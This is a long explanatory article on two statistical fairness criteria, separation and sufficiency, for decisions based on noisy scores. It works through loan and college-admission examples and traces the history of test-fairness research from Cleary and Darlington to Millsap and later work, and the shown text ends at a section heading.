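# Sufficiency and separation: two fairness criteria for decisions based on noisy scores, and why they conflict

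## Scores, thresholds and the two criteria

Separation and sufficiency are two statistical criteria for judging whether a score treats groups of people fairly. Lenders, courts, employers and colleges use scores computed from a person's records, and make decisions by comparing each score with a cut-off. Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a given score or decision in every group. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score or decision have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Psychologists argued over versions of both criteria for test scores from the 1960s on. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and researchers soon proved theorems about when both criteria can hold together. Work on those theorems continues, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics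 for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) contains a proof for outcomes with more than two classes.

A bank must decide whether to approve loan applications. A is the group an applicant belongs to, such as an ethnic group or an age band. Y is the outcome the bank cares about, with Y = 1 if the applicant would default on the loan and Y = 0 if the applicant would repay it. S is the score, which the bank calculates before anyone can know Y. Here it estimates the chance of default, from 0 to 1, so a higher score means a higher estimated risk (in commercial credit scores, a higher number means a lower risk). R is the decision, with R = 1 if the bank flags the applicant and refuses the loan, and R = 0 if it lends.

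If a good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses it 4, lending to someone whose chance of default is s earns (1 − s) × 1 − s × 4 on average, which is negative when s is above 0.2. A bank that wants to maximize profit therefore sets a threshold at 0.2, lending to everyone below it and refusing everyone above it. This threshold depends on the bank's gains and losses, not on the applicant's group. So if S is close to the true chance of default, a single threshold is the most profitable rule within each group as well as overall, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

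In the loan case, nobody finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank never made. The definitions below still treat Y as a fact about every applicant, so anyone who wants to check them on real data has to fill in the missing outcomes.

### Why scores are noisy

If S always equalled Y, the bank would refuse exactly the people who would default, and both criteria would hold. No bank has such a score, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will get one for life outcomes years in the future.

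In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) investigated why life outcomes are hard to predict by following up a contest. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict American teenagers' school grades at age 15, using 12,942 survey variables on each child and family from between birth and age 9. The best model accounted for 19% of the variance in grades among children outside its training data. The team then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child had done far better or far worse than that model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, reported a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. During the term when grades were measured, he was attending an online school from the family basement and often playing video games instead, which no survey at age 9 could have recorded.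 His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

The general point has a standard formula behind it. Write X for everything on file about a person and f(X) for the prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Prediction error has two parts. Learning error is the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same file, and more data or a better algorithm can shrink it. The rest is irreducible error, which exists because people with identical files still have different outcomes. A bank may know precisely that 30% of applicants with a certain file will default without knowing which ones. In their interviews, Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error: events after the data collection, features that nobody measured, and features that the survey measured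 too coarsely. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, if people with identical files default at rate p, the irreducible error is the variance p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) covers a broad range of life outcomes, again with rich data on individuals over many years. Predictability was often low, as it was for school grades, and machine learning added little to what a simple procedure could do.

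Credit scores are noisy as well, and more so for some people than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers to data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. Rejected mortgage applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the study looked at whether they defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan. Its main measure of accuracy was the AUC, which is the probability that a random defaulter has a riskier score than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Differences in the credit files themselves, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained roughly half of the gap.

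Groups can differ in how accurate the score is and in how common the outcome is. On the second difference, the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* (2026) reports research in which US credit scores differ starkly by race, education, parental income and place, even after the researchers control for income. The gaps exist at the start of adulthood. Young adults' repayment records typically begin to diverge over small bills, such as phone and utility bills, well before anyone has a mortgage.

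### The table and the criteria

Cross the two decisions with the two outcomes, and every applicant falls into one of four cells.

| | Y = 1: would default | Y = 0: would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **R = 1: bank refuses** | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| **R = 0: bank lends** | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" here just means Y = 1 or R = 1, however unwelcome. Five quantities come out of the table.

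| Quantity | From the counts | As a probability | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | P(Y = 1) | share of applicants who would default |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | P(R = 1 given Y = 0) | share of would-be repayers whom the bank refuses |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | P(R = 0 given Y = 1) | share of would-be defaulters who get a loan |
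| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1 given R = 1) | share of refused applicants who would have defaulted |
| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | P(Y = 1 given R = 0) | share of borrowers who default |

The denominators of the two error rates are column totals, while those of PPV and FOR are row totals. The denominator is worth checking, because even good sources sometimes get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to be positive, but that share is the false discovery rate, which equals 1 − PPV. Papers also differ in which outcome they call positive. Many papers on lending set Y = 1 for repayment and R = 1 for granting the loan, which swaps the two error rates and turns PPV into 1 − FOR. This relabeling doesn't change either criterion.

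Separation holds for a score when S is independent of A given Y, written S ⊥ A | Y. Applicants who would repay must have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so must applicants who would default. For a decision, the condition is R ⊥ A | Y, which means that every group has the same FPR and the same FNR. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named this condition equalized odds, and much of the machine-learning literature uses their name. They also noted that applying a threshold to a score preserves separation. If the would-be repayers in two groups have the same distribution of scores, then the same fraction of them lies above any cut-off, so every decision that depends on the score alone also satisfies separation.

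Sufficiency conditions on the score rather than the outcome, requiring Y ⊥ A | S. Among applicants with a score of 0.3, for example, the share who would default must be the same in every group. Once the bank has the score, learning an applicant's group doesn't improve its forecast. For a decision, the condition is Y ⊥ A | R, which means equal PPV and equal FOR across groups. Some writers call equal PPV alone predictive parity, while Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the term for both equalities. The narrower sense is more convenient because "sufficiency" can then refer to the pair.

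A score can satisfy sufficiency without being a probability. Suppose the bank marks applicants from 0 to 100, and a mark of 60 goes with a default rate of 30% in every group. If each of the other marks also has a default rate that is the same across groups, the marks satisfy sufficiency, even though 60 is not a probability of default. Calibration within groups is stricter, because it requires the score to equal that probability: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a. A score that is calibrated within groups also satisfies sufficiency, since the right-hand side does not depend on a. Conversely, a score that satisfies sufficiency needs only relabelling to become calibrated within groups, with each mark replaced by its default rate, so that 60 becomes 0.30. The same relabelling works for every group because, under sufficiency, each mark has the same default rate in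 all of them.

Scores are often calibrated within groups even when nobody aims for it. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a flexible model with enough representative, well-measured data produces scores close to the true probability of the outcome given all the recorded information about a person. If that information also predicts the person's group well, the probability already takes group into account.

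Applying a threshold to a score preserves separation but usually not sufficiency. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, and the refused applicants all have scores of 0.6 or 0.9, perfectly calibrated in both groups. In one group 100 people score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, so 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 would have defaulted, a PPV of 75%. In the other group 20 people score 0.9 and 180 score 0.6, so 18 + 108 = 126 of the 200 would have defaulted, a PPV of 63%. Although each score means the same thing in both groups, the PPVs differ because the refused applicants in each group have a different mix of scores. Benger and Ligett stress that this happens even when the score is the exact probability of the outcome.

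A bank can also satisfy either criterion while knowing nothing about an applicant beyond their group. A bank that decided by tossing a coin would satisfy separation, and a bank that gave every applicant their group's default rate as a score would satisfy calibration within groups. The criteria constrain how accuracy and error vary across groups, but they don't require the score to predict default well.

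A third criterion, independence (also called demographic parity), requires equal selection rates across groups (R ⊥ A), regardless of Y. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, and that a bank could satisfy it by selecting applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

Separation and sufficiency suit people in different positions. An applicant who would repay a loan cares how likely the bank was to reject her, and whether equally reliable applicants from other groups ran the same risk. This is a question about R given Y. The loan officer can see her score but not Y, so he wants to know what the score indicates about repayment, and whether it indicates the same thing for everyone. This is a question about Y given S. Mitchell and colleagues divide the criteria along these lines, with separation closer to the view of the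 people being judged and sufficiency closer to that of the decision-maker. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle which criterion matters more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the maxim supports both, depending on whether "alike" means having the same outcome or the same score.

### One test, two groups of a thousand

Nothing so far rules out satisfying both criteria. Suppose a bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group H (for high), the base rate of default is 50%, so 500 would default, and in group L (for low) it is 20%, so 200 would. These rates are far too high for a real bank, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The bank uses one test that flags 80% of would-be defaulters and clears 80% of would-be repayers in both groups. Because the test is equally accurate for both, thin credit files or a badly fitted model in one group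 cannot explain the results that follow.

| | H: would default | H: would repay | L: would default | L: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Bank lends | 100 | 400 | 40 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

Calculated down the columns, the false positive rate is 20% in both groups (100/500 in group H and 160/800 in group L). The false negative rate is also 20% in both (100/500 in group H and 40/200 in group L), so separation holds exactly. A reliable applicant in either group has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly refused.

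Sufficiency fails here because PPV and FOR, which are calculated along the rows, both differ between the groups. In group H the bank refuses 500 people, of whom 400 would have defaulted, so PPV is 80%. In group L it refuses 320, of whom 160 would have defaulted, so PPV is 50%. Among the people who get loans, 100 of 500 default in group H, a FOR of 20%, and 40 of 680 default in group L, a FOR of about 6%. The same test is used for both groups, yet half of the refusals in group L are mistakes, compared with a fifth in group H. This is because group L has 800 reliable applicants and only 200 unreliable ones. The test wrongly rejects a fifth of the 800 and correctly rejects four fifths of the 200, which is 160 people in each case.

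The bank could calibrate its score without changing its decisions. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* does this in a smaller example, and the same method works here. Each applicant's score is the default rate among people in the same group with the same test result: 0.8 or 0.2 in group H, and 0.5 or about 0.06 in group L. This score is calibrated within groups by construction, and a single threshold at 0.3 reproduces the bank's old decisions, with their equal error rates. A calibrated score and equal error rates can therefore coexist, as long as calibration is a property of the score and the error rates are properties of the decision. But the PPVs are still 80% and 50%, and the score itself now violates separation, because people who would default have an average score of 0.68 in group H and about 0.41 in group L.

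The bank could instead be stricter about whom it flags in group L. Suppose that the raw test marks follow bell curves of equal width among defaulters and repayers. Then a higher cut-off for group L could flag about 76 of its 200 would-be defaulters and 19 of its 800 would-be repayers. PPV in group L would be 76/95 = 80%, the same as in group H. But the false positive rate in group L would fall to about 2%, while group H's stayed at 20%, and the false negative rate in group L would rise from 20% to 62%. A reliable applicant in group H could fairly complain that she is about eight times as likely to be refused as one in group L. FOR would also differ, at about 14% in group L and 20% in group H, so the bank would have given up separation and met only the PPV half of sufficiency.

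Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, remark that researchers and practitioners are commonly told they must choose one criterion or the other. A few invented figures are weak evidence that this choice is unavoidable. The 80% test might simply be a poor one for these two groups, and a better test or pair of thresholds might satisfy both the applicant and the loan officer.

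## 1966 to 1976: rival definitions of a fair test

The psychologist Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that the choice is usually unavoidable. He was writing about tests for college admission and hiring. Their fairness had become a legal question in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by institutions that receive federal money, which include most universities. Black applicants had lower average scores on many tests, and psychologists had no agreed way to tell whether a test was biased or was accurately measuring the effects of unequal schooling. As Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, researchers proposed a series of mathematical definitions of fairness in the decade after 1966. Several were identical to ones that computer scientists proposed some forty years later.

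The courts did little to define a fair test. In 1964 an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for a deprived background. The state's supreme court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

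In this literature, the positive outcome is desirable. Y is performance in college or on the job, S is the test score, and R = 1 means the college admits or the employer hires the applicant. Some definitions also require a pass mark on Y to separate people who would succeed from those who would fail. A false negative is then an applicant who would succeed but whom the college or employer rejects.

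### One prediction line for everyone

T. Anne Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, the main American college admission test. Colleges predicted applicants' grades by fitting one straight line to past students' scores and grades. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) defined a test as biased for members of a group if the predictions from this common line are consistently too high or too low for them. She added that "unfair" fits mainly when the predictions are too low. If the line predicts a grade average of 2.4 for everyone who scores 500, but Black students with that score go on to average 2.7, a college that relies on the line will reject some Black applicants who would have done better than white applicants it accepts.

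Cleary's condition is that E(Y | S = s, A = a), the average outcome at each score, is the same in every group. Sufficiency is slightly stronger because it requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each score to match. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is the share of positives, which determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions are the same, provided that the regression line fits.

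She applied the definition to three racially integrated colleges, but had trouble finding enough data. Administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges turned out to have too few for the analysis. Most colleges also kept no record of race. At the first college she studied, two people independently judged each student's race from identification photographs, and she checked their judgments against a list from the NAACP. The lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did differ at the third, in the southwest, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students there than they earned.

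Cleary rightly drew no general conclusion from three colleges. The second had only 148 Black students among about 10,000 full-time students, so finding no difference there is weak evidence that the lines coincide. Temp (1971), in another report called *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 institutions, looking especially for underprediction of Black students' grades. In 1973 the psychologist Nancy Cole described this pattern as very rare in the published studies. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicts Black students' grades, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the grades themselves may be more biased than the test.

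In 1966, Robert Guion proposed a similar idea for employment, defining unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of being hired. In 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned this into a rule that sets each group's cut-off at the score where an applicant's chance of success reaches the same minimum, say 70%. A profit-maximizing bank would also use a single minimum chance of success for all groups.

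### The applicant who would succeed

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a common line can still lead to lopsided selection. On his definition, a college should admit a share of each group in proportion to the share that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would do well enough, the two groups' admission rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In the four-cell table, (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) must be equal across groups. The bank's 80% test fails this condition because it flags 500 people in group H, where 500 would default, and 320 people in group L, where only 200 would. Thorndike's definition applies to how a test is used rather than to the test itself, so a college could make selection fair, in his sense, by giving the groups different cut-offs on the same test.

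His ratio depends heavily on the pass mark for performance, the level that counts as doing well enough. Suppose that performance follows a bell curve in each group, and that the minority's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the pass mark is the majority's average, the minority's success rate is 62% of the majority's. Lowering the mark by one standard deviation raises that figure to 82%, and raising it by one reduces the figure to 42%. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* makes the more general objection that, under the usual assumptions, a suitable pass mark can make any disparity in selection consistent with Thorndike's rule.

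In *Bias in Selection*, Cole thought Thorndike was right to consider fairness from the applicant's point of view but had picked the wrong quantity. An applicant who would succeed wants to know her own chance of getting in. Cole's "equal opportunity model" therefore requires that chance, P(R = 1 | Y = 1), to be equal across groups. This is equivalent to equal false negative rates, which is half of separation. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the same condition in 2016 under almost the same name.

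Cole compared the definitions on five invented cases, two of them from Thorndike. In one of Thorndike's cases, a college has 100 places for 400 majority and 100 minority applicants. Scores and performance follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 in each group. The minority's average is one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower on performance, so 50% of the majority and 31% of the minority would succeed. Both groups have the same prediction line. Cole calculated the shares each rule selects, and the other figures below follow from the same assumptions. Each cell gives the minority first.

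| Rule | Share of applicants selected | Share selected among those who would succeed | Share who succeed among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common line (Cleary) | 4.5% / 23.9% | 10% / 37% | 74% / 76% |
| Proportional to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% / 21.6% | 27% / 34% | 63% / 77% |
| Equal opportunity (Cole) | 16.4% / 20.9% | 32% / 32% | 61% / 78% |

The score in this example satisfies sufficiency exactly, but under a single cut-off a capable minority applicant is less than a third as likely to get a place as a capable majority applicant. Cole's rule removes that difference, and only slightly fewer of the college's 100 entrants succeed, about 75 instead of 76. But the minority entrants now succeed much less often than the majority entrants, which a college that cares about sufficiency would count as a defect.

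Her strongest argument concerns tests that barely predict performance in one group. The prediction line for that group is nearly flat, so even high scorers get predictions close to the group's average. If that average is below what the college wants, almost nobody from the group gets in. In one of Cole's cases, nearly 16% of the minority would have succeeded, but the common-standard rules admitted none of them. Under her rule, the college must admit more people from the group when the test is poor, so the institution that chose the bad predictor bears the consequences. In the two cases where this effect was largest, the success rate among entrants fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. Cole conceded that her rule, like Thorndike's, treats everyone above the pass mark as equally successful, which suits a college that cares about graduation better than one that cares about top grades.

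In 1973, Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values but did not recommend requiring them. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired Cole's condition with equal false positive rates, which together give separation. They also paired Linn's condition with equal false omission rates, which together give sufficiency of the decision.

Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because they thought each requires unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this argument wrongly claimed the first pair requires equal base rates. The bank's 80% test is a counterexample, since its error rates are equal for groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. The second pair doesn't require equal base rates either. If 80% of the selected and 20% of the rejected would succeed in both groups, a group with half its members selected has a base rate of 50%, and a group with one sixth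 selected has a base rate of 30%. Either pair can be satisfied alone, but difficulty arises when someone wants both.

### Darlington's correlations

Thorndike had remarked that fairness based on individuals' predicted performance and fairness based on the results for groups "will always be in conflict". Darlington's 1971 paper made the conflict precise by expressing the definitions in terms of correlations. Let A be 1 for members of the group with the higher average performance and 0 for the other group. Then r(A,Y) measures how far the groups differ in performance, r(S,Y) measures how well the test predicts performance, and r(A,S) measures how far the groups differ on the test. Given the first two correlations, each definition of fairness determines what the third should be.

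Start with Cleary's condition. If one line serves both groups, then group has no remaining linear relationship with performance once the score is taken into account. Statisticians call this a zero partial correlation of A and Y given S. The numerator of that partial correlation is r(A,Y) − r(A,S) × r(S,Y), and setting it to zero gives

r(A,S) = r(A,Y) / r(S,Y).

The separation-like condition swaps the roles of score and outcome. People who perform equally well should have the same average score whatever their group, so the partial correlation of A and S given Y must be zero. Its numerator is r(A,S) − r(A,Y) × r(S,Y), which gives

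r(A,S) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y).

A test that meets both conditions must have r(A,Y) / r(S,Y) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y). Multiplying through by r(S,Y) and collecting terms leaves

r(A,Y) × (1 − r(S,Y)²) = 0.

Either group and performance are uncorrelated (r(A,Y) = 0), or the test predicts performance perfectly (r(S,Y) = 1). A correlation of −1 between test and performance also solves the equation, but that would be a perfect test with its scale reversed.

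Darlington set r(A,Y) at 0.2 in his illustration. If r(S,Y) is 0.5, the sufficiency-like condition requires r(A,S) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the separation-like condition requires r(A,S) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The value of 0.5 is realistic, since Cleary cites a study of eight predominantly Black colleges in which the median correlation between SAT verbal scores and first-year grades was about 0.5.

These correlations are easier to picture as gaps between group averages. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 with group means that the averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart. So the groups differ by 0.4 in performance, and the gap on the test should be 0.8 under one condition and 0.2 under the other. No single gap can satisfy both. The two values differ because predictions from a noisy measure shrink toward the average, whether we predict performance from the test or the test from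 performance. At a correlation of 0.5 between the two, a gap of 0.8 on the test predicts a gap of 0.4 in performance, which is the true gap, but a gap of 0.4 in performance predicts a gap of only 0.2 on the test.

The noisier the test, the further apart the two demands, by a factor of 1 / r(S,Y)². The table keeps r(A,Y) at 0.2.

| r(S,Y) | r(A,S) for the sufficiency-like condition | r(A,S) for the separation-like condition | Ratio |
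|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 25 |

Below the last row, the sufficiency-like condition has no solution because it would require a correlation greater than 1. If a test predicts performance less well than group membership does, group membership must still improve the prediction once the test score is known. Higher up the table, the same condition awkwardly allows a less predictive test to have a larger gap between groups and still count as fair.

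Thorndike's definition becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y) in this scheme, or 0.2 in every row. This is the geometric mean of the other two values, so it is a compromise between them. Darlington warned against it, writing that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He also listed r(A,S) = 0, the correlation version of demographic parity, but said little about it.

His argument for the separation-like condition was causal. Ability affects test performance, so if group has no effect on scores except through ability, the condition should hold. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected in 1976 that Y in these studies is usually something like a grade average four years later, not ability, and so cannot have caused a score on an entrance exam. The causal argument works better for a trait that exists when the person takes the test, and psychologists later called the corresponding requirement measurement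 invariance.

The proof also has a mathematical limit, because zero partial correlation is usually a weaker condition than conditional independence. Suppose that everyone in one group who scores 500 ends up with a grade average of 2.5, while in the other group half of those who score 500 get 2.0 and half get 3.0. If the two groups have the same mean grade average at every score, and these means lie on a straight line, the partial correlation is zero. But someone who scores 500 has no chance of reaching 3.0 in the first group and a 50% chance in the second, so sufficiency fails.

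Neither condition implies the other. If the true relationship between score and outcome is curved, a straight line's errors can correlate with group even when each score means the same thing in both groups. The two conditions coincide if scores and outcomes follow joint bell curves with the same spread and correlation in each group, as in the college example above. General proofs that sufficiency and separation conflict, covering yes-or-no outcomes and any distribution of scores, came only in 2016 and 2017.

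### Why the research stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection, opening with Petersen and Novick's paper. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that work on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped after that issue.

Petersen and Novick had themselves argued for giving up the search. They thought that rules demanding parity between groups could end up legitimizing the discrimination they were meant to correct, and obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. They wanted institutions to maximize expected utility instead, which Petersen developed in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (1976). In a simple version, the college assigns a value to each success and each failure among those it admits. If a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1, it should admit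 anyone whose chance of success is above one half. If it values a success by a disadvantaged applicant at 2, its threshold for those applicants drops to one third.

Darlington had proposed something similar in 1971, which he called "cultural optimality". A college would decide how many points of performance, k, it was willing to give up to admit a minority applicant, and then select on predicted performance with that allowance built in. With k at half a standard deviation, the college in Cole's example would admit 20% of each group. Cole disliked this favoritism and worried that it could lead to many failures. Both proposals make the value judgment explicit as a number that someone has to choose and defend, but neither provides a way to choose it.

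Hunter and Schmidt argued that the definitions express rival moral positions, individualism (selecting people on their own predicted merits) and proportional representation, and that statistics cannot decide between them. Linn agreed in the same year that "values are implicit in the models." Darlington had shown that the main definitions conflict. If choosing among them depends on values, psychologists had no technical problem left to solve, and the choice was as much a job for legislators and courts as for psychometricians.

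Many researchers turned to an easier problem, detecting bias in individual test questions. Under Janice Scheuneman's 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Researchers usually measure ability by the total score on the test, so they don't need data on later performance. But this method cannot detect a bias that affects the whole test, as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) explains.

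The Commission also reports that most testing experts preferred differential prediction, which is Cleary's approach, so the sufficiency-like definition prevailed in practice, although no one had refuted the others. Starting in 1981, the US Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own racial or ethnic group on its aptitude test. Congress outlawed such race-based score adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ruled out the most direct way for an employer to apply Thorndike's or Cole's rival rule.

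In 1973, Cole urged colleges and employers to adopt her model widely. By 1989, when she was executive vice president of the Educational Testing Service, she told the Commission that validity and fairness "cannot be represented by a single number from a single approach". In *The New Faces of Fairness*, Cole and Zieky (2001) called the results of all this research "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no generally accepted method for deciding whether a test is fair.

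## 1997 to 2008: why an unbiased but noisy test errs unequally across groups

Test developers can check questions one at a time to aim for a test on which equally able people from different groups have the same chance of any score. Many psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s apparently assumed that such a test would also predict grades equally well for every group. In 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap proved that it usually cannot if the groups differ in average ability. Random error in the scores causes the problem, even when the errors are the same size for everyone.

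### Equal measurement, unequal prediction

Let θ be the ability behind the score, and suppose that each person's score is

S = θ + e,

where e is random error from things like lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep. The error averages zero, doesn't depend on θ, and has the same distribution in every group. There are again two groups, H and L, but here H has the higher average ability and L the lower. The reason for the difference, which might be unequal schooling, doesn't affect the arithmetic.

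A test satisfies measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group, or S ⊥ A | θ. This is separation with exact ability as the outcome, and the test above satisfies it. The matching form of sufficiency, θ ⊥ A | S, requires people with the same score to have the same distribution of ability in every group. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) argues that psychologists who assess individuals need something close to this sufficiency, because they see a client's score but never the client's ability. Yet in guidelines that Sočan quotes, the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations treats equal average scores at each level of a trait as enough for raw scores to "have the same meanings" across groups.

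They can still have different meanings because of how error works. Within one group, scores vary partly because abilities vary and partly because of error. The share of the variance that comes from ability is the test's reliability,

k = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(e)).

If ability and error both follow bell curves, people in group g who score S have an average ability of

E[θ | S, g] = m_g + k(S − m_g),

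where m_g is the group's average ability. Someone who scores 10 points above the group's average is probably both abler and luckier than most, so the best estimate keeps only a fraction k of those 10 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Truman Kelley published the formula for test scores in 1927.

Now let average ability be 0.5 in group H and −0.5 in group L, and let ability and error both have a variance of 1, so that k = 0.5. The estimated ability of someone who scores 0 is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25 in group H, and −0.25 in group L. On average, the error makes a score of 0 understate ability in group H and overstate it in group L. At every score, the difference in expected ability between the groups is (1 − k)(m_H − m_L), or 0.5 here. A reliability of k = 0.9 would reduce it to 0.1, and only a perfect test would remove it.

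The difference can be small in practice. Sočan reanalyzed a ten-question resilience scale on which more educated people averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher than less educated people. The scale's reliability was 0.79 for the more educated group and 0.84 for the less educated group. Among people who score at the less educated group's average, expected resilience is about 0.07 standard deviations higher for the more educated. Above a score of 32.8 out of 40, it is higher for the less educated, because the more educated group's scores are noisier.

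Predicted grades differ in the same way. If a student's grade average is Y = a + bθ plus some unrelated noise, then

E[Y | S, g] = a + b(1 − k)m_g + bkS.

Cleary's definition of an unbiased test requires this line to be the same in both groups. The slopes match only if k does, and because the error is the same in both groups, k matches only if ability varies equally in them. Even then, the line is higher for the group with the higher average ability. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010) recounts that Millsap proved both points for tests and outcomes that depend linearly on one shared trait. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which the lines differ in height even though measurement is the same in both groups. Except in special cases such as a perfect test, measurement and prediction can both be the same across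 groups only if the groups have the same average and spread of ability.

A single line fitted to everyone lies between the two groups' own lines, so it predicts grades that are too high for group L. The later SAT studies found this pattern for Black students. In 2008, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts suggested in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that regression to the mean may partly explain it. They cautioned that the groups may not really differ in the ability the test measures, and that other causes, such as the pressure of negative stereotypes, could also hold students back.

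The same data can support opposite accusations of bias. Suppose grades measure ability as noisily as the test does, so that Y is also θ plus an error with variance 1. Among students who score 0 on the test, group H averages 0.25 in grades and group L averages −0.25, so the test seems too generous to group L. Among students with a grade average of 0, group H averages 0.25 on the test and group L averages −0.25, so the test seems too harsh on group L. Both patterns appear even though the test measures everyone in the same way. Borsboom and colleagues suspect that psychologists missed this because they treated grades as if they were ability itself. They may also have assumed that if one line predicts grades from scores in both groups, one line must also predict scores from grades.

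### Correcting the score for group

A college could fix its predictions by replacing each score with the estimate that takes group into account, T = m_g + k(S − m_g). In the example, T is 0.5S + 0.25 in group H and 0.5S − 0.25 in group L. People with the same T then have the same distribution of ability in both groups, a bell curve centered on T with variance 0.5, so sufficiency holds exactly. But a person of ability θ gets an average T of (1 − k)m_g + kθ, which is half a point higher in group H than in group L. On the original scale, the correction is equivalent to subtracting one point, the standard deviation of ability within each group, from every score in group L.

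If the college leaves the scores alone, equally able people from the two groups get the same score on average, but people with the same score differ in average ability depending on their group. Correcting the scores removes that difference, but equally able people from different groups then get different scores on average.

Building the correction into the test would not avoid the problem. Millsap noted in 2007 that developers could make a test satisfy Cleary's definition by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. Borsboom and colleagues consider this a strong reason to define bias by measurement rather than prediction. They add that a predictive definition depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they measure it. Their argument about how to define "bias" is persuasive, but a college still has to decide whom to admit based on scores because it cannot observe ability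 directly.

Borsboom and colleagues also quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes tests as measurements from tests as contests. A doctor making a diagnosis should use whatever she knows about the patient's group. A college should not use the education of applicants' mothers to choose between two applicants with the same score. In Wainer's words, "Measurements must be as accurate as possible. Contests must be as fair as possible." Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree but accept that others may not. The distinction is less helpful for loans, where the bank wants an accurate measurement of risk and the applicant is in a contest for credit.

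The dilemma also arises for models that learn from data. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) assumed nearly ideal conditions: unlimited data, correct outcomes, the same true relationship between features and outcomes for everyone, and the same noise in everyone's recorded features. A linear model that ignored group still predicted too low on average for one group and too high for the other. The gap was proportional to the difference between the groups' average features. A model that used group was correct on average for both groups, but it made different predictions for people with identical true features.

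Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, which covered crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school students' grades. For the model that ignored group, the gap in average error grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were already similar. They also found that if the two groups come to have the same average, the gap disappears at once for a model that ignores group, but a model that uses group continues to penalize the group that used to be behind until enough new data dilute the old.

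### Cutting ability into "suitable" and "unsuitable"

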